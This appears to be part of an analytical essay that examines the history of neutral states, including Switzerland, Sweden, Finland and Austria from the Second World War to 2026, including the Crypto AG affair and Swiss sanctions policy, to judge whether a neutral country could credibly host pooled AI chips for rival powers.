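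It is harder to show that each favour was necessary. In February 1942 Germany asked Switzerland for 25 locomotives and got them. It then asked for 25 more and suspended coal deliveries to press the demand, but the Swiss refused. The two countries had no trade treaty from January to June 1943. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wanted to cut off raw materials until the Swiss gave in, but Hitler refused because he did not want to lose Swiss supplies altogether. The treaty that followed gave Germany somewhat less than before. The Swiss also never threatened to stop the coal trains to Italy, although these were among the things Germany valued most. Eizenstat argues in his foreword to the 1997 study that the neutrals went on helping Germany long after they had any good reason to fear invasion. That criticism is fair for the gold purchases of 1944 and 1945 but too harsh for 1940.

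The humanitarian defence is stronger for Sweden than for Switzerland. Sweden took in as many as 7,000 Danish Jews in 1943. Switzerland also sheltered many refugees, but in 1938 it had asked Germany to mark the passports of German Jews, and in 1942 it closed its border when it was one of the last places Jewish refugees could reach. According to RFE/RL, Eizenstat said at the launch of the 1997 study that neutrality had too often been "a pretext for avoiding moral considerations".

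Both countries were also useful to the Allies. Swiss suppliers smuggled watch jewels by post to Britain and the United States for use in fuses and aircraft. The Swiss National Bank bought more than twice as much gold from the Allies as from Germany, though the purchases are not equivalent because the Allies owned their gold lawfully. Defenders of neutrality are right that such services bring protection. In January 1945 Joseph Grew, a senior American diplomat, advised against pressing the Swiss too hard because they would be useful in rebuilding Europe.

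In a single summer, Germany got the leave trains, the first Swiss credit and a one-sided arms ban without invading either country. Much of what followed looked like ordinary business, and the Swiss government treated it that way. It left decisions about gold to the National Bank and decisions about freight to the railway managers, who asked for political guidance and seldom got a clear answer. At a chip site, similar decisions could fall to whoever schedules the computing or issues the export licences, so the owners would need to watch those offices as closely as they watch physical access to the site.

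## Neutrality in the Cold War: Soviet limits and secret Western ties

No foreign army attacked Switzerland, Sweden, Austria or Finland during the Cold War. Defenders of neutrality count this as a success. Critics reply that Moscow supervised the neutrality of Finland and Austria, and that all four countries secretly helped the West while claiming to be neutral.

What the great powers asked of the neutrals in peacetime, and how often they got it, is better evidence in this dispute than the absence of war, because nobody attacked NATO members Norway and Denmark either. In Europe the Soviet army invaded only its own allies. One of them, Hungary, declared itself neutral on 1 November 1956 and appealed to the United Nations, and Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later. Judging by the peacetime evidence, the critics are largely right about the secret help, but Moscow had far more influence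 over Finland than over Austria.

### Finland and the consultation clause

In February 1948 Stalin proposed a defence treaty to Finland's president, Juho Kusti Paasikivi, and mentioned the ones he had just made with Hungary and Romania. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia the same month. The Finnish diplomat Eero Wuori told Paasikivi that the Russians wanted to isolate Finland and make it look like part of the Eastern bloc, according to JKPaasikivi.fi's *YYA and the fear of a coup in spring 1948*.

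Paasikivi held out for milder terms. Country Studies credits him with convincing the Soviets that they would have to use force to get their way, which they were reluctant to do in the tense spring of 1948. The treaty signed on 6 April obliged Finland to resist an attack by Germany or its allies, but Finnish troops would fight only on Finnish territory and in Finnish waters.

Article 2, the consultation clause, obliged the two governments to confer if such an attack threatened. A Finnish spokesman said the governments would decide by negotiation whether a threat existed, according to a news report of the time, Papers Past's *Finns Conclude Ten-Year Military Pact with Russia*. Formally, then, Moscow could not declare an emergency by itself, but it could ask for talks whenever it liked. The clause became broader when West Germany joined NATO in 1955, because the United States and most of Western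 Europe became Germany's allies.

The Soviet Union first put pressure on Finland through trade. After the election of July 1958, the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm formed a government that included conservatives and left out the Communists, who led the largest group in parliament. Moscow withdrew its ambassador and suspended trade talks. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) puts the communist countries' share of Finnish exports in the early Cold War at between a fifth and a quarter, so Finnish firms had a lot to lose. Fagerholm's government fell in December. President Urho Kekkonen met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Leningrad the following month, and trade resumed.

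On 30 October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Moscow invoked the treaty and asked for consultations, citing a threat from West Germany. Kekkonen faced an election in January, and several parties had united behind a rival, Olavi Honka. Kekkonen flew to Novosibirsk, where Khrushchev agreed on 24 November to postpone the talks but asked Finland to monitor developments in northern Europe. Honka withdrew the same day. Kekkonen won easily and stayed in office until 1982.

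Historians disagree about whether the Soviet note was mainly a warning to West Germany and its Nordic allies or a way of keeping Kekkonen in power. Either way, Moscow had affected who governed Finland twice in just over three years without sending troops. It never got the consultations, and it had already returned its base at Porkkala in 1956. An owner of pooled chips would find this kind of influence hard to challenge, because Finnish politicians formally made every decision.

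Finnish editors and publishers also learned to avoid offending Moscow. The publisher Tammi turned down *The Gulag Archipelago*, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's book on the Soviet labour camps, and a Swedish publisher released the first volume in Finnish in 1974. In 1973, parliament extended Kekkonen's term by four years without an election. His supporters argued that only he could get Moscow to tolerate a trade agreement with the European Community, the forerunner of the EU.

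West German politicians and commentators popularised the word "Finlandization" in the 1960s and 1970s as a warning of what might happen to their country if it drifted away from NATO. Those who think the word describes Finland fairly cite the episodes above and the Finnish politicians who used Moscow's approval against their rivals. Those who reject it point out that Finland held free elections, kept its army and private industry, and signed a trade agreement with the European Community in 1973. They add that the Finns had fought the Soviet Union twice and understood the dangers of refusing Soviet demands better than their critics did.

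The word describes the self-censorship well enough, but it misleads if it suggests that Finland was sliding into the Soviet bloc, since Finland's ties with the West grew stronger over the period. Korhonen wrote on the treaty's 25th anniversary that its articles on friendship and cooperation had come to matter more in practice than the military ones, though as a Finnish foreign ministry official he had a professional interest in saying so. *Dismantling the Soviet Security System* (Kansikas, 2017) describes the treaty as one of the bilateral agreements through which Moscow controlled its sphere of influence. The two countries negotiated its end only between 1989 and 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing.

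Soviet supervision also missed a good deal of Western intelligence work involving Finns. Jensen-Eriksen reports that the Finnish security police worked with American and British intelligence against Finnish communists and the KGB, and that Norwegian intelligence sent Finnish war veterans into the Soviet Union to gather information about the Red Army.

### Austria's bargain with its occupiers

The State Treaty of May 1955 set conditions for Austria's independence. It banned any political or economic union with Germany and forbade Austria to have nuclear weapons or guided missiles. Austria also had to give the Soviet Union 150 million dollars' worth of goods and 10 million tons of oil in exchange for oilfields and factories that Soviet forces had seized as German property.

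The treaty does not mention neutrality. Austria's parliament adopted the neutrality law separately, after the deadline for the last foreign troops to leave, so the four powers had no right under the treaty to decide what neutrality required.

Both blocs gained from the bargain. West Germany had just joined NATO, and the Soviet Union could now be sure that western Austria would not follow and close the neutral gap between NATO's northern and southern members. Khrushchev could also use Austria to show the Germans what they might get by leaving NATO. The Western powers got Soviet troops out of Vienna and eastern Austria, and Austria remained a democracy with a market economy. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had already said in 1954 that neutrality was honourable if a country chose it freely.

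In July 1958, during a crisis in Lebanon, American aircraft carrying troops and supplies from West Germany to the Middle East crossed the Tyrol without permission. Austria publicly protested the violation of its neutrality, and Washington expressed regret. The protest is some evidence that Austria was even-handed, though it risked fairly little by protesting. Anyone could see the aircraft, the Americans had other routes, and Austria had almost no means of forcing them to land.

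Soviet objections to Austria's trade policy lasted much longer. When Austria sought an association with the European Community in the early 1960s, Moscow argued that West Germany dominated the Community, so an association would amount to the economic union with Germany that the State Treaty forbade. Austria settled for a free-trade agreement in 1972. When Austria applied for full membership in July 1989, the Soviet government sent a note of concern within weeks, but dropped the matter as the Soviet Union collapsed. Austria joined in 1995.

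It is hard to say how much the Soviet objection delayed Austria, because there were other obstacles, including Italy, which blocked the association talks in 1967 over a dispute about South Tyrol. But Austrian governments took the objection seriously for almost three decades, and Moscow never had to back it with force. A chip agreement could create the same problem if its wording let one owner object to the host's trade or alliances in general. The parties could reduce this risk by having the host make promises only about the site.

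### Sweden's secret preparations

Swedish governments said the country stayed out of alliances in peacetime so that it could be neutral in war. In 1959 the prime minister, Tage Erlander, told parliament that this policy ruled out preparing for military cooperation with members of a great-power alliance, or even discussing it. The Commission on Neutrality Policy, an official Swedish inquiry, later used top-secret archives and questioned more than 200 people. Its report, *Had there been a war* (1994), concluded that Erlander's statement was deliberately misleading.

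The preparations reflected Swedish commanders' belief that they could not hold off a Soviet attack for long without help. They expected the most useful help to be American and British bombing of Soviet airfields and ports. This required little joint planning, but it did require communications and ways to keep Swedish gunners from shooting at friendly aircraft.

Much of Sweden's secret cooperation with the West was small and technical. The air force built radio links to control centres in Denmark and Norway, which engineers could have connected to NATO's network. In the early 1960s the defence staff had a secure telex line to the American air force headquarters in Wiesbaden, West Germany. About 30 officers had secret wartime assignments, either to serve at Swedish embassies abroad or to receive foreign officers in Sweden. A few runways near the east coast were longer and wider than Swedish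 aircraft needed. The commission thought they were most likely built that way so that damaged Western bombers could land on their way back from the Soviet Union.

In 1951, with Erlander's consent, the defence minister, Allan Vougt, went well beyond this by sending the British government a memorandum on Sweden's forces and war planning. The British replied two years later with proposals, which Swedish commanders welcomed. Ministers were more cautious, and Vougt turned down an invitation to London to discuss coordinating the two countries' defences.

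The commission found no joint war plans and no Western promise to defend Sweden. It concluded that the preparations were compatible with international law and left Sweden free to stay out of a war. That is correct under neutrality law, because the law applies only during a war and Sweden had never promised permanent neutrality. A permanently neutral state also has duties in peacetime, so it would have had more trouble justifying the runways.

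The legal question would hardly have mattered to a Soviet planner. The shortest routes for Western bombers to important Soviet targets crossed Sweden, and the Western powers evidently assumed that Swedish fighters would let the bombers through. Until the early 1960s, Sweden could not have stopped aircraft flying at high altitude even if it had tried. The Soviet Union would therefore have been reckless to count on Swedish airspace as a barrier.

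Later historians have been harsher than the commission, which had little access to American documents from the 1960s. Jensen-Eriksen quotes the historian Mikael Nilsson, who calls Sweden "a trusted ally" of the United States, and Simon Moores, who wrote that Swedish weapons pointed east. A 2002 inquiry for the Swedish government found that foreign military technology was very important to Swedish defence between 1969 and 1989, and therefore to the policy of neutrality. To be credibly neutral, Sweden needed a strong army, which required Western technology. This dependence gave the United States leverage. It held back advanced weapons in the late 1940s, partly to show its displeasure with Swedish neutrality, and became more generous once Sweden began to limit its trade with the East.

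Soviet agents could have measured the runways, but they would have needed a source inside the Swedish military to find the telex line or the list of officers. They had at least one such source in Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air force colonel who spied for the Soviet Union until his arrest in 1963. The Commission on Neutrality Policy thinks Moscow very probably suspected that Sweden was cooperating with the West, but the commission is unsure what difference certainty would have made. Certainty might have made the Soviet Union readier to violate Swedish territory, or it might have deterred an attack by showing that Western help would come quickly.

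Swedish voters knew less about their country's secret preparations with the West than the Soviet government did. Most of the cabinet probably did not know their full extent either, so even honest ministers could not have told a chip owner the truth.

### The embargo that neutrals joined in private

In 1949 and 1950, the United States and its European allies set up a secret committee in Paris, which became known as CoCom, to stop sales of strategic goods to communist countries. It was an ancestor of today's controls on AI chips. Such an embargo fails if a country outside it can make the same goods and keeps selling them. Switzerland and Sweden could make many of the embargoed goods, and both refused to join.

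The United States wanted the two countries to apply the same limits whether or not they joined. It delayed sales of scarce materials to Sweden, and in June 1951 Dag Hammarskjöld, a senior Swedish official who later led the United Nations, reached an unofficial agreement with the American ambassador. Sweden would not pass on American strategic goods to the East and would avoid selling its own where possible. According to Jensen-Eriksen, the government told firms to turn down orders from the East and to say they lacked capacity or raw materials, rather than give the real reason.

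Switzerland at first offered to keep its strategic exports to Eastern Europe at what it called a normal level, roughly that of 1949–50. This satisfied Britain and France but not the United States, which blocked many Swiss purchases of essential goods. In a July 1951 telegram published by the US State Department, the American negotiator, Harold Linder, complained that the Swiss idea of normal trade would let that year's exports reach double the 1949–50 level. On 23 July, Linder and the Swiss trade official Jean Hotz reached the Hotz-Linder agreement, under which Switzerland would cut exports of many strategic goods to an "essential" level.

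The agreement was oral, which made it easy to deny. Swiss officials had warned the Americans as early as 1949 that the government would have to deny any intention of cooperating if their talks became public. Swissinfo (2024) probably overstates the pressure when it writes that Bern had no choice because Washington threatened economic sanctions. A neutral is much easier to coerce into something it partly wants to do, and the British diplomat E. A. W. Bullock thought at the time that the Swiss wanted to protect their trade with the West but were also "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians".

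Neutrality law allowed the agreement, because the blocs were not in a declared war and a neutral may restrict its trade as it likes in peacetime. But the agreement damaged Switzerland's neutrality policy, because Switzerland had privately agreed, at one bloc's request, to treat the two differently. Its sales to the East were small and mattered mainly as a way to show that it treated both blocs alike.

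The economic harm to Moscow was small. Swiss machine exports suffered, but other trade with the East was already shrinking for other reasons. Switzerland ended the agreement in September 1954, after CoCom relaxed its lists, but kept some restrictions. It still wanted to appear independent in later years. According to the CIA's *Switzerland*, a declassified assessment of Swiss controls on technology, Bern refused to consult American officials about sensitive exports because that would have been close to joining CoCom.

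Austria and Finland also cooperated. American committees in Vienna and Helsinki monitored shipments from the United States, with unofficial help from local officials. Austria had worked with the Americans on this since 1948, but it lost much of its ability to check its own trade when it liberalised imports and exports in December 1955. Finland kept Western goods from reaching the Soviet Union but refused to stop selling the tankers and copper it produced itself, the only clear refusal among the four countries. Finland depended on Soviet trade and had the Soviet army on its border, so it could not have met every American demand even if it had wanted to.

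Staying outside CoCom did not always give the neutrals more freedom. As a member, Denmark could argue against American proposals and found allies in doing so. Sweden had to keep proving that it could be trusted, and its ball-bearing maker SKF ended up stricter than some competitors in NATO countries. The neutrals did keep a good share of the trade that remained legal, supplying about half of the non-communist world's exports to communist Europe during the Korean War.

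Communist governments could see some of this. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings in Sweden bought them from NATO countries instead, and inferred that Sweden was cooperating with the West. Soviet officials complained that Switzerland was still too strict after 1954. They could not have proved that an oral agreement existed, but a buyer who keeps a record of refused orders does not need that proof. The owners of pooled chips could use the same method by logging every delay and refusal at the site and comparing how the host treated each owner.

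### Crypto AG

For about half a century, the Swiss company Crypto AG, based near Zug, sold cipher machines that gave American intelligence a way to read its customers' messages. It sold to more than 120 countries. A Washington Post investigation, carried by the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, used internal CIA and German histories to show that the CIA and West German intelligence controlled the company.

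The founder, Boris Hagelin, was a Swedish inventor who had grown rich making cipher machines for the American army. In 1951 he agreed over dinner in Washington to sell his best models only to countries the United States approved. At first, other customers got older, weaker machines. In 1967 the company released an electronic model with inner workings designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service. The CIA and the West German foreign intelligence service bought the company in 1970 for about 5.75 million dollars and hid their ownership behind a law firm in Liechtenstein. The Germans sold their share in 1993 to the CIA, which owned the company until 2018.

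Machines of this general type produce a long stream of characters that looks random and add it to the message, one character at a time. The recipient's machine has the same secret setting, so it can produce the same stream and subtract it. The method is safe only if nobody else can predict the stream and it never repeats. Suppose a sender enciphers two messages, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with the same stretch of stream, *k*. An eavesdropper who subtracts one intercepted text from the other gets

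(*p*₁ + *k*) − (*p*₂ + *k*) = *p*₁ − *p*₂

The stream has cancelled out, leaving the difference between two ordinary texts. A codebreaker can often separate the texts by guessing common words.

Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised in the 1960s that an electronic machine could seem to produce an endless random stream while repeating itself at short intervals. The rigged machines had no hidden transmitter and did not give away their keys, so the NSA still had to intercept the messages, but decoding them could take seconds instead of months. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and weak ones for the rest.

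Iran, Saudi Arabia, Libya, Argentina, India, Pakistan and the Vatican bought machines from Crypto, and American codebreakers could read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's traffic. During the Falklands War of 1982, the United States passed intelligence from Argentine messages to Britain. According to the National Security Archive, the machines also let the CIA listen in as South American generals plotted coups. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they suspected the company's Western ties.

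Swiss neutrality helped to sell Crypto AG's machines. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, observes that companies in Switzerland benefit from the country's neutral image and that foreign intelligence services may want to use them as cover for that reason. Buyers in Tehran, for example, paid partly for that image and were worse off for trusting it.

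### What Swiss officials knew about Crypto

According to the GPDel's inquiry, the foreign intelligence service learned in the autumn of 1993 that American and German services owned Crypto and that the company exported weak encryption machines. Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew this, and they did not tell the defence minister. When federal police investigated Crypto in 1994, the service told them it had no sign that foreign intelligence was behind the company.

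The Swiss service then gathered technical details so that it could break the weak machines itself, and later got those details reliably with the Americans' agreement. The GPDel concluded that this was intelligence cooperation, that it was legal under Swiss law, and that the Swiss authorities therefore shared responsibility for what Crypto did. It criticised the service for not informing ministers. The first defence minister to learn of the cooperation was Viola Amherd, in 2019, when journalists were already working on the story.

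According to the CIA's history, Georg Stucky, a member of parliament on Crypto's board, told Kaspar Villiger, the defence minister in the 1990s, who really owned the company. Villiger thinks he discussed Crypto with Stucky but does not remember hearing about its owners, and Stucky denied having known who they were. The committee could not determine which account was correct.

Experts also disagree about whether the affair broke neutrality law. Swissinfo quotes Oliver Diggelmann, an expert on international law in Zurich, who thinks it clearly did, because a permanently neutral state cannot act almost automatically as one side's ally. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel says the question arises only if the authorities knew. By that test the Falklands episode would probably not count, since it came 11 years before the intelligence service found out in 1993. After that, the answer depends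 on whether three intelligence officials count as "the authorities", though the distinction would not have mattered to a government whose messages the CIA was reading.

The Swiss state could have found out much earlier. In 1977 Crypto's former head of research told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken machines for export. The police turned to the army's signals office, which wanted to test a suspect machine from abroad but did not get one until 1982, from a neighbouring country. In 1983 the office reported that it could neither prove nor disprove the charge, although the machine's circuits did not quite match the manual. The police investigated again in 1994 and 1995. They questioned the salesman Hans Bühler, whom Iran had jailed for nine months as a suspected spy, and 20 other people connected with the company. They traced its ownership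 only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein.

The designers had planned for such tests by requiring that any weakness escape the usual statistical checks and look like a mistake if anyone found it. When Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War, a company adviser working for the CIA blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and the Argentines kept buying.

Yet two of Crypto's own engineers, Mengia Caflisch and Jürg Spörndli, concluded that they could break one model by comparing about 100 characters of enciphered text with the original. They could study every step of the machine's internal workings and had the skill to understand them, while buyers had only the finished machine.

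According to the GPDel, checks showed that Crypto always sold secure machines to the Swiss government, which could examine them and influence their design. But a second Swiss company sold weak machines to federal agencies, including the intelligence services, before the defence ministry discovered the problem. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) notes that Swiss public television later identified the company as Omnisec.

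Users of a checking centre for AI chips would be in the same position as Crypto's customers unless each could examine the equipment as closely as Caflisch and Spörndli did. Users could place little trust in the host's assurance, even if its ministers gave it in good faith. Each rival would need its own engineers on site, with access to the designs and the right to take any machine apart.

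## Switzerland and Austria since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

Switzerland and Austria, which had secretly helped the West during the Cold War, did so openly after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, by applying the European Union's sanctions. Both governments say that neutrality has adapted, as it has before. Critics in Moscow, and some in Bern and Vienna, say that a country that punishes one side in a war is no longer neutral, and that the punished side is right not to trust it. Switzerland is the better test because it had to disappoint both the United States and Russia in this period.

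### Four days in February 2022

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Switzerland declined to adopt the EU's sanctions and only tried to stop people from using the country to evade them. Banks had to report sanctioned people's accounts but did not have to block them, according to *First bold, then opportunistic* by the Swiss campaign group Public Eye. Three days after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the economy minister, Guy Parmelin, still hoped to keep this policy. The government's first measures restricted travel by sanctioned Russians and barred banks from doing new business with them, but did not freeze the money they already had in Switzerland.

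Most of the outside pressure came from Europe. On Friday 25 February the European Commission urged Switzerland to follow its lead, noting that the country was "part of Europe" though not in the EU, according to a report in Air Freight News. Over the weekend opposition politicians, leading Swiss newspapers and other governments criticised the Federal Council, which changed course on Monday. *Switzerland joins sanctions against Russia, but claims it remains legally neutral* (Northam, 2022) also puts EU pressure first in explaining the decision.

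According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia* (2022), Switzerland immediately froze the assets of everyone on the EU's sanctions lists, including President Putin, and closed its airspace to Russian aircraft that afternoon. It also extended its trade restrictions on Crimea to the parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that Ukraine no longer controlled. The freeze covered 363 people and four companies, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland backs full EU sanctions against Russia* (2022). Russians held about 10.4 billion francs in Switzerland in 2020. The defence minister, Viola Amherd, said the country was preparing for Russian retaliation through energy supplies, refugee flows and cyberattacks.

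It is hard to say how far Switzerland was coerced into imposing sanctions. Most of the main Swiss parties wanted tough sanctions, so foreign governments were pressing for something that much of the country already favoured. The Federal Council named the scale of the Russian attack as the deciding factor. Swiss motives were similarly mixed in 1951, when officials cut strategic exports to the East under American pressure but also did not want to arm the Soviet Union.

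In 2022 the Swiss government reversed an eight-year-old policy over a weekend, whereas during the Second World War the Swiss National Bank kept buying German gold for about two years after the Allies had publicly warned it to stop. A chip owner that feared being sanctioned as Russia was would have to assume that the host could change its policy before the chips could be moved out. Under a freeze of the kind Switzerland ordered, a sanctioned company would still own its chips but could not sell them or earn money from them.

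### Can a country impose sanctions and stay neutral?

The Swiss government argues that freezing a bank account breaks none of the duties of a neutral listed by its Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), which concern military matters such as arms exports and the use of territory. It therefore treats economic sanctions as part of neutrality policy, which it may adjust. Simon Plüss, who heads the federal office for export controls and sanctions, argues that sanctions let Switzerland stay neutral and still take responsibility for the international legal order, according to the Swiss Federal Council.

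Ignazio Cassis, then the Swiss president, went further when he announced the sanctions in 2022, saying that "playing into the hands of an aggressor is not neutral." On this view, doing nothing would have favoured Russia. The Hague Conventions offer little support for this argument, because they give a neutral the same duties toward an attacker and its victim. If neutrality means not helping aggressors, the Swiss government has to decide in every war who the aggressor is, and it will find it easier to call some countries aggressors than others. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Switzerland called for respect for the UN Charter but did not freeze American assets.

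The right-wing Swiss People's Party warned at the time that sanctions would put the country's neutral status at risk. A legal argument for this view could rest on Article 9 of the 1907 convention, which requires a neutral that restricts trade in goods of use to an army to apply the restriction to both sides. The rule doesn't cover financial sanctions, but it does cover some trade sanctions, such as the limits on dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) and jet fuel in the Swiss ordinance on the war in Ukraine. Whether Switzerland complies with Article 9 therefore depends on whether it applies the same limits to Ukraine, as it plainly does for finished weapons.

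Even a lawful sanction can damage neutrality policy, which is meant to convince other states that a country will stay neutral. If Russia stopped believing in Swiss neutrality, the policy failed with the state that had the most reason to test it.

### The Gepard ammunition

Germany asked Switzerland twice in 2022 for permission to send Ukraine 12,400 Swiss-made rounds for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank that can shoot down drones and cruise missiles. Germany had bought the rounds decades earlier. Switzerland refused both times, and it turned down similar requests from Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland eases arms export rules as its industry is shunned by Europe*. Robert Habeck, the German vice chancellor, said publicly that he could not understand the decision.

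Switzerland had just joined these countries' sanctions when it refused to allow arms shipments to Ukraine, so it was not simply doing what the West wanted. Its consistent principle was to help Ukraine economically but not militarily. If it had allowed the shipments, Russia could have claimed Swiss arms as well, on the grounds of equal treatment.

Swiss law made it easier for ministers to refuse Habeck. In late 2021, before the invasion, parliament had decided to ban arms sales to countries at war, and foreign buyers of Swiss arms had to promise not to pass them on to conflict zones. Ministers could therefore tell him that the decision was not theirs to make. A country hosting pooled AI chips would be in a stronger position if its parliament had decided how to handle difficult cases before any request arrived.

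Switzerland lost arms sales by refusing to let buyers re-export its weapons to Ukraine. About 80 percent of Swiss military exports go to other European countries, and some of these buyers began to avoid Swiss suppliers because they did not want ammunition that another government could stop them from sharing in a war. ThePrint reported that Brigitte Häberli-Koller, a member of the upper house, told colleagues that "our neighbouring countries no longer buy from us". By the end of 2025, parliament had voted to loosen the export rules.

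### Russia turns down a Swiss go-between

Switzerland's usual service in a war is to act as a protecting power. In August 2022 it agreed with Ukraine to represent Ukrainian interests in Russia, mainly so that Ukrainians living there could get consular help. This required Russia's consent. Russia refused the day after Switzerland confirmed the talks, according to Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine*. Ivan Nechayev, a Russian foreign ministry spokesman, said Switzerland had "lost its status of a neutral state" by joining sanctions he called illegal, and could not act as an intermediary or a representative, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Russia says Swiss no longer neutral, can't act as go-between with Ukraine* (2022).

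Russia's refusal is the clearest evidence that a great power stopped accepting Swiss neutrality. Defenders of neutrality cannot dismiss it, because they argue that a neutral survives by being useful to every side, and Russia declined Switzerland's service, citing the sanctions. Ukraine was still willing to use Switzerland, even in the same year that the Swiss withheld ammunition from Ukraine's army.

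Russia's behaviour has been less absolute than Nechayev's statement. Switzerland has represented Russia in Georgia, and Georgia in Russia, since March 2009. The FDFA's *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Russia*, written after the sanctions began, still describes this as a current service. The FDFA's *Ukraine* (2026) reports that Russian negotiators also took part in talks with Ukraine and the United States in Geneva in February 2026. Moscow seems to have refused Swiss help when refusing hurt Ukraine and did Russia little harm, and accepted it when it was convenient.

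Russia may have stopped believing in Swiss neutrality in 2022 and later returned because it needed somewhere to meet, or it may have called Switzerland "no longer neutral" to punish it for the sanctions. Either way, Russia risked very little by sending diplomats to Geneva, since they could fly home the same evening. Leaving expensive hardware in Switzerland for years would take far more trust, and nothing Russia has done since 2022 suggests that it trusts Switzerland that much.

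### The American tariffs of 2025

In August 2025 the United States put a 39 percent tariff on many Swiss goods. The rate for the EU was 15 percent, which left Swiss machine builders and watchmakers at a large disadvantage to competitors across the border. President Trump objected to Switzerland's large trade surplus with the United States, not to its neutrality.

In November the two governments announced a framework that lowered the rate to 15 percent. Switzerland would cut its duties on American industrial goods, seafood and limited quantities of meat, and Swiss companies would invest 200 billion dollars in the United States. They also promised to cooperate on economic security. Washington was then asking several trading partners, under the same heading, to bring their export controls and investment screening closer to its own. The framework was a nonbinding statement of intent, so it did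 not oblige Switzerland to copy American sanctions or export controls.

Still, the tariff produced large concessions in about three months from a rich country that had done nothing to provoke it. The United States needed no troops and hardly any diplomacy, and it could make the same threat over an inspector's access to a data centre. The Swiss concessions were commercial, however, and governments usually find it easier to give up customs duties than a principle that most of their voters care about. The next year, Switzerland had to respond to an American request that touched neutrality itself.

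### Refusing the United States during the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The war was between states and the Security Council had not authorised it, so neutrality law could apply. But the Swiss government did not apply it at once. The foreign ministry said the decision depended on how long and how intense the fighting was, and Foreign Minister Cassis admitted that it was unclear when the threshold would be reached. In the first days of the war, Swissinfo's *Swiss neutrality* set out many reasons for Bern to hesitate. Switzerland and the United States were negotiating a trade agreement and had only recently repaired their relations. The United States was also the second-biggest buyer of Swiss war materiel, after Germany, with deliveries worth about 74 million francs in the first nine months of 2025. Switzerland was buying American F-35 fighter jets,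 and Swissinfo asked whether Washington might hold back deliveries if Bern blocked arms exports.

On 14 March 2026, two weeks into the Mideast war, Switzerland's Federal Council ruled on five American requests to cross Swiss airspace. It refused two reconnaissance flights planned from the next day and allowed one maintenance flight and two flights by transport aircraft, according to AFP's *Switzerland refuses US overflights linked to Mideast war* (2026).

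Swissinfo's *Switzerland refuses two US requests for flyovers linked to Iran war* (2026) reports that the government also set rules for later requests. Officials could approve flights that were clearly unrelated to the war, as well as humanitarian and medical flights, such as those carrying the wounded. They were to refuse requests if the number rose above the normal average and they could not establish what the flights were for. American state aircraft kept their annual permit, but it no longer covered flights that would support the war. A chip host could sensibly borrow the rule about unexplained flights, because it requires the great power to show that its request is innocent and does not require an inspector to prove the opposite.

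The decision on arms came on 20 March. The Swiss Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026) explains that Switzerland could not license new exports of war materiel to the United States while the conflict lasted, because Article 22a of the War Materiel Act bars them to a country in an international armed conflict. Switzerland had issued no new licences since the war began. Licences granted earlier stayed valid because officials had decided that the goods had no relevance to the war "at present". A group of experts from the economics, foreign and defence ministries would keep reviewing them, along with exports of dual-use goods.

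The exception for existing licences is the weakest part of the Swiss position. Iran was getting no Swiss weapons because Switzerland had long taken part in sanctions against it, and Israel had received no definitive licences for years, so only one belligerent could go on receiving Swiss arms. The government can answer that goods irrelevant to the war give nobody an advantage in it. That may well be right, but outsiders have to trust the judgment of an expert panel on which Iran was not represented.

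The two weeks before the first decision are also a problem, because a short war could end before a neutral government had decided that it was a war. An owner of pooled chips would want the agreement to specify what happens on the first day of fighting, rather than let the host judge when the fighting is serious enough to count as a war.

Switzerland had also banned American military overflights and restricted arms exports during the Kosovo war of 1999 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The 2026 decisions look slightly softer, since two transport aircraft got through and old arms contracts continued. But the pattern has lasted through three wars over 27 years, and each time Switzerland turned down the United States. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel said beforehand that applying neutrality law would show that Switzerland meant to act as it had in the past, while not applying it would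 suggest that the country was downgrading its neutrality.

The United States does not appear to have punished Switzerland, although AFP notes that Trump fiercely criticised Britain for hesitating to let American forces use its bases and threatened Spain with trade measures for refusing. Perhaps the American government accepted neutrality as an excuse that NATO allies could not offer. It is at least as likely that two reconnaissance flights mattered much less than airbases, because aircraft can fly round Switzerland.

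The United States also needed the Swiss in Tehran, where they had represented American interests for decades. The Swiss embassy closed on 11 March, and the ambassador and the last five Swiss staff left Iran by land, but Switzerland kept the channel between the two governments open from outside the country. After the ceasefire of 8 April, Bern consulted Washington and Tehran and sent a team of four to prepare to reopen the embassy, according to the FDFA's *Situation in the Middle East* (2026). The ministry's timeline gives no date for a return to normal arms licensing.

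On 21 June American and Iranian delegations met at the Bürgenstock, a hotel complex above Lake Lucerne, to discuss how to carry out a memorandum of understanding between their governments. Cassis met the American vice president, JD Vance, there and said that Switzerland had trusted relations with both capitals, according to Dawn's *US VP Vance, Swiss FM meet on sidelines of Lake Lucerne summit* (2026). Pakistan and Qatar mediated the talks. Switzerland's part was to provide a discreet and reliable setting, according to the FDFA's *Memorandum of Understanding between the USA and Iran* (2026). Although this was a smaller role than mediating, two governments that had been at war that spring both agreed to use a Swiss site, and a chip host would also provide a secure building for other people's business.

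The hardest case for sceptics of neutrality to explain would be a neutral state that refused something a great power badly wanted and went unpunished, although the power could easily have punished it. Switzerland in 2026 meets most of that description. It refused the United States during the Iran war and went unpunished, although the United States had shown only months earlier how much it could hurt Swiss exporters. But the United States did not badly want what Switzerland refused. The case shows that Switzerland will refuse a friendly great power in a small matter at some risk to itself, but not whether it would do so in a large one.

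### Two votes in the autumn of 2026

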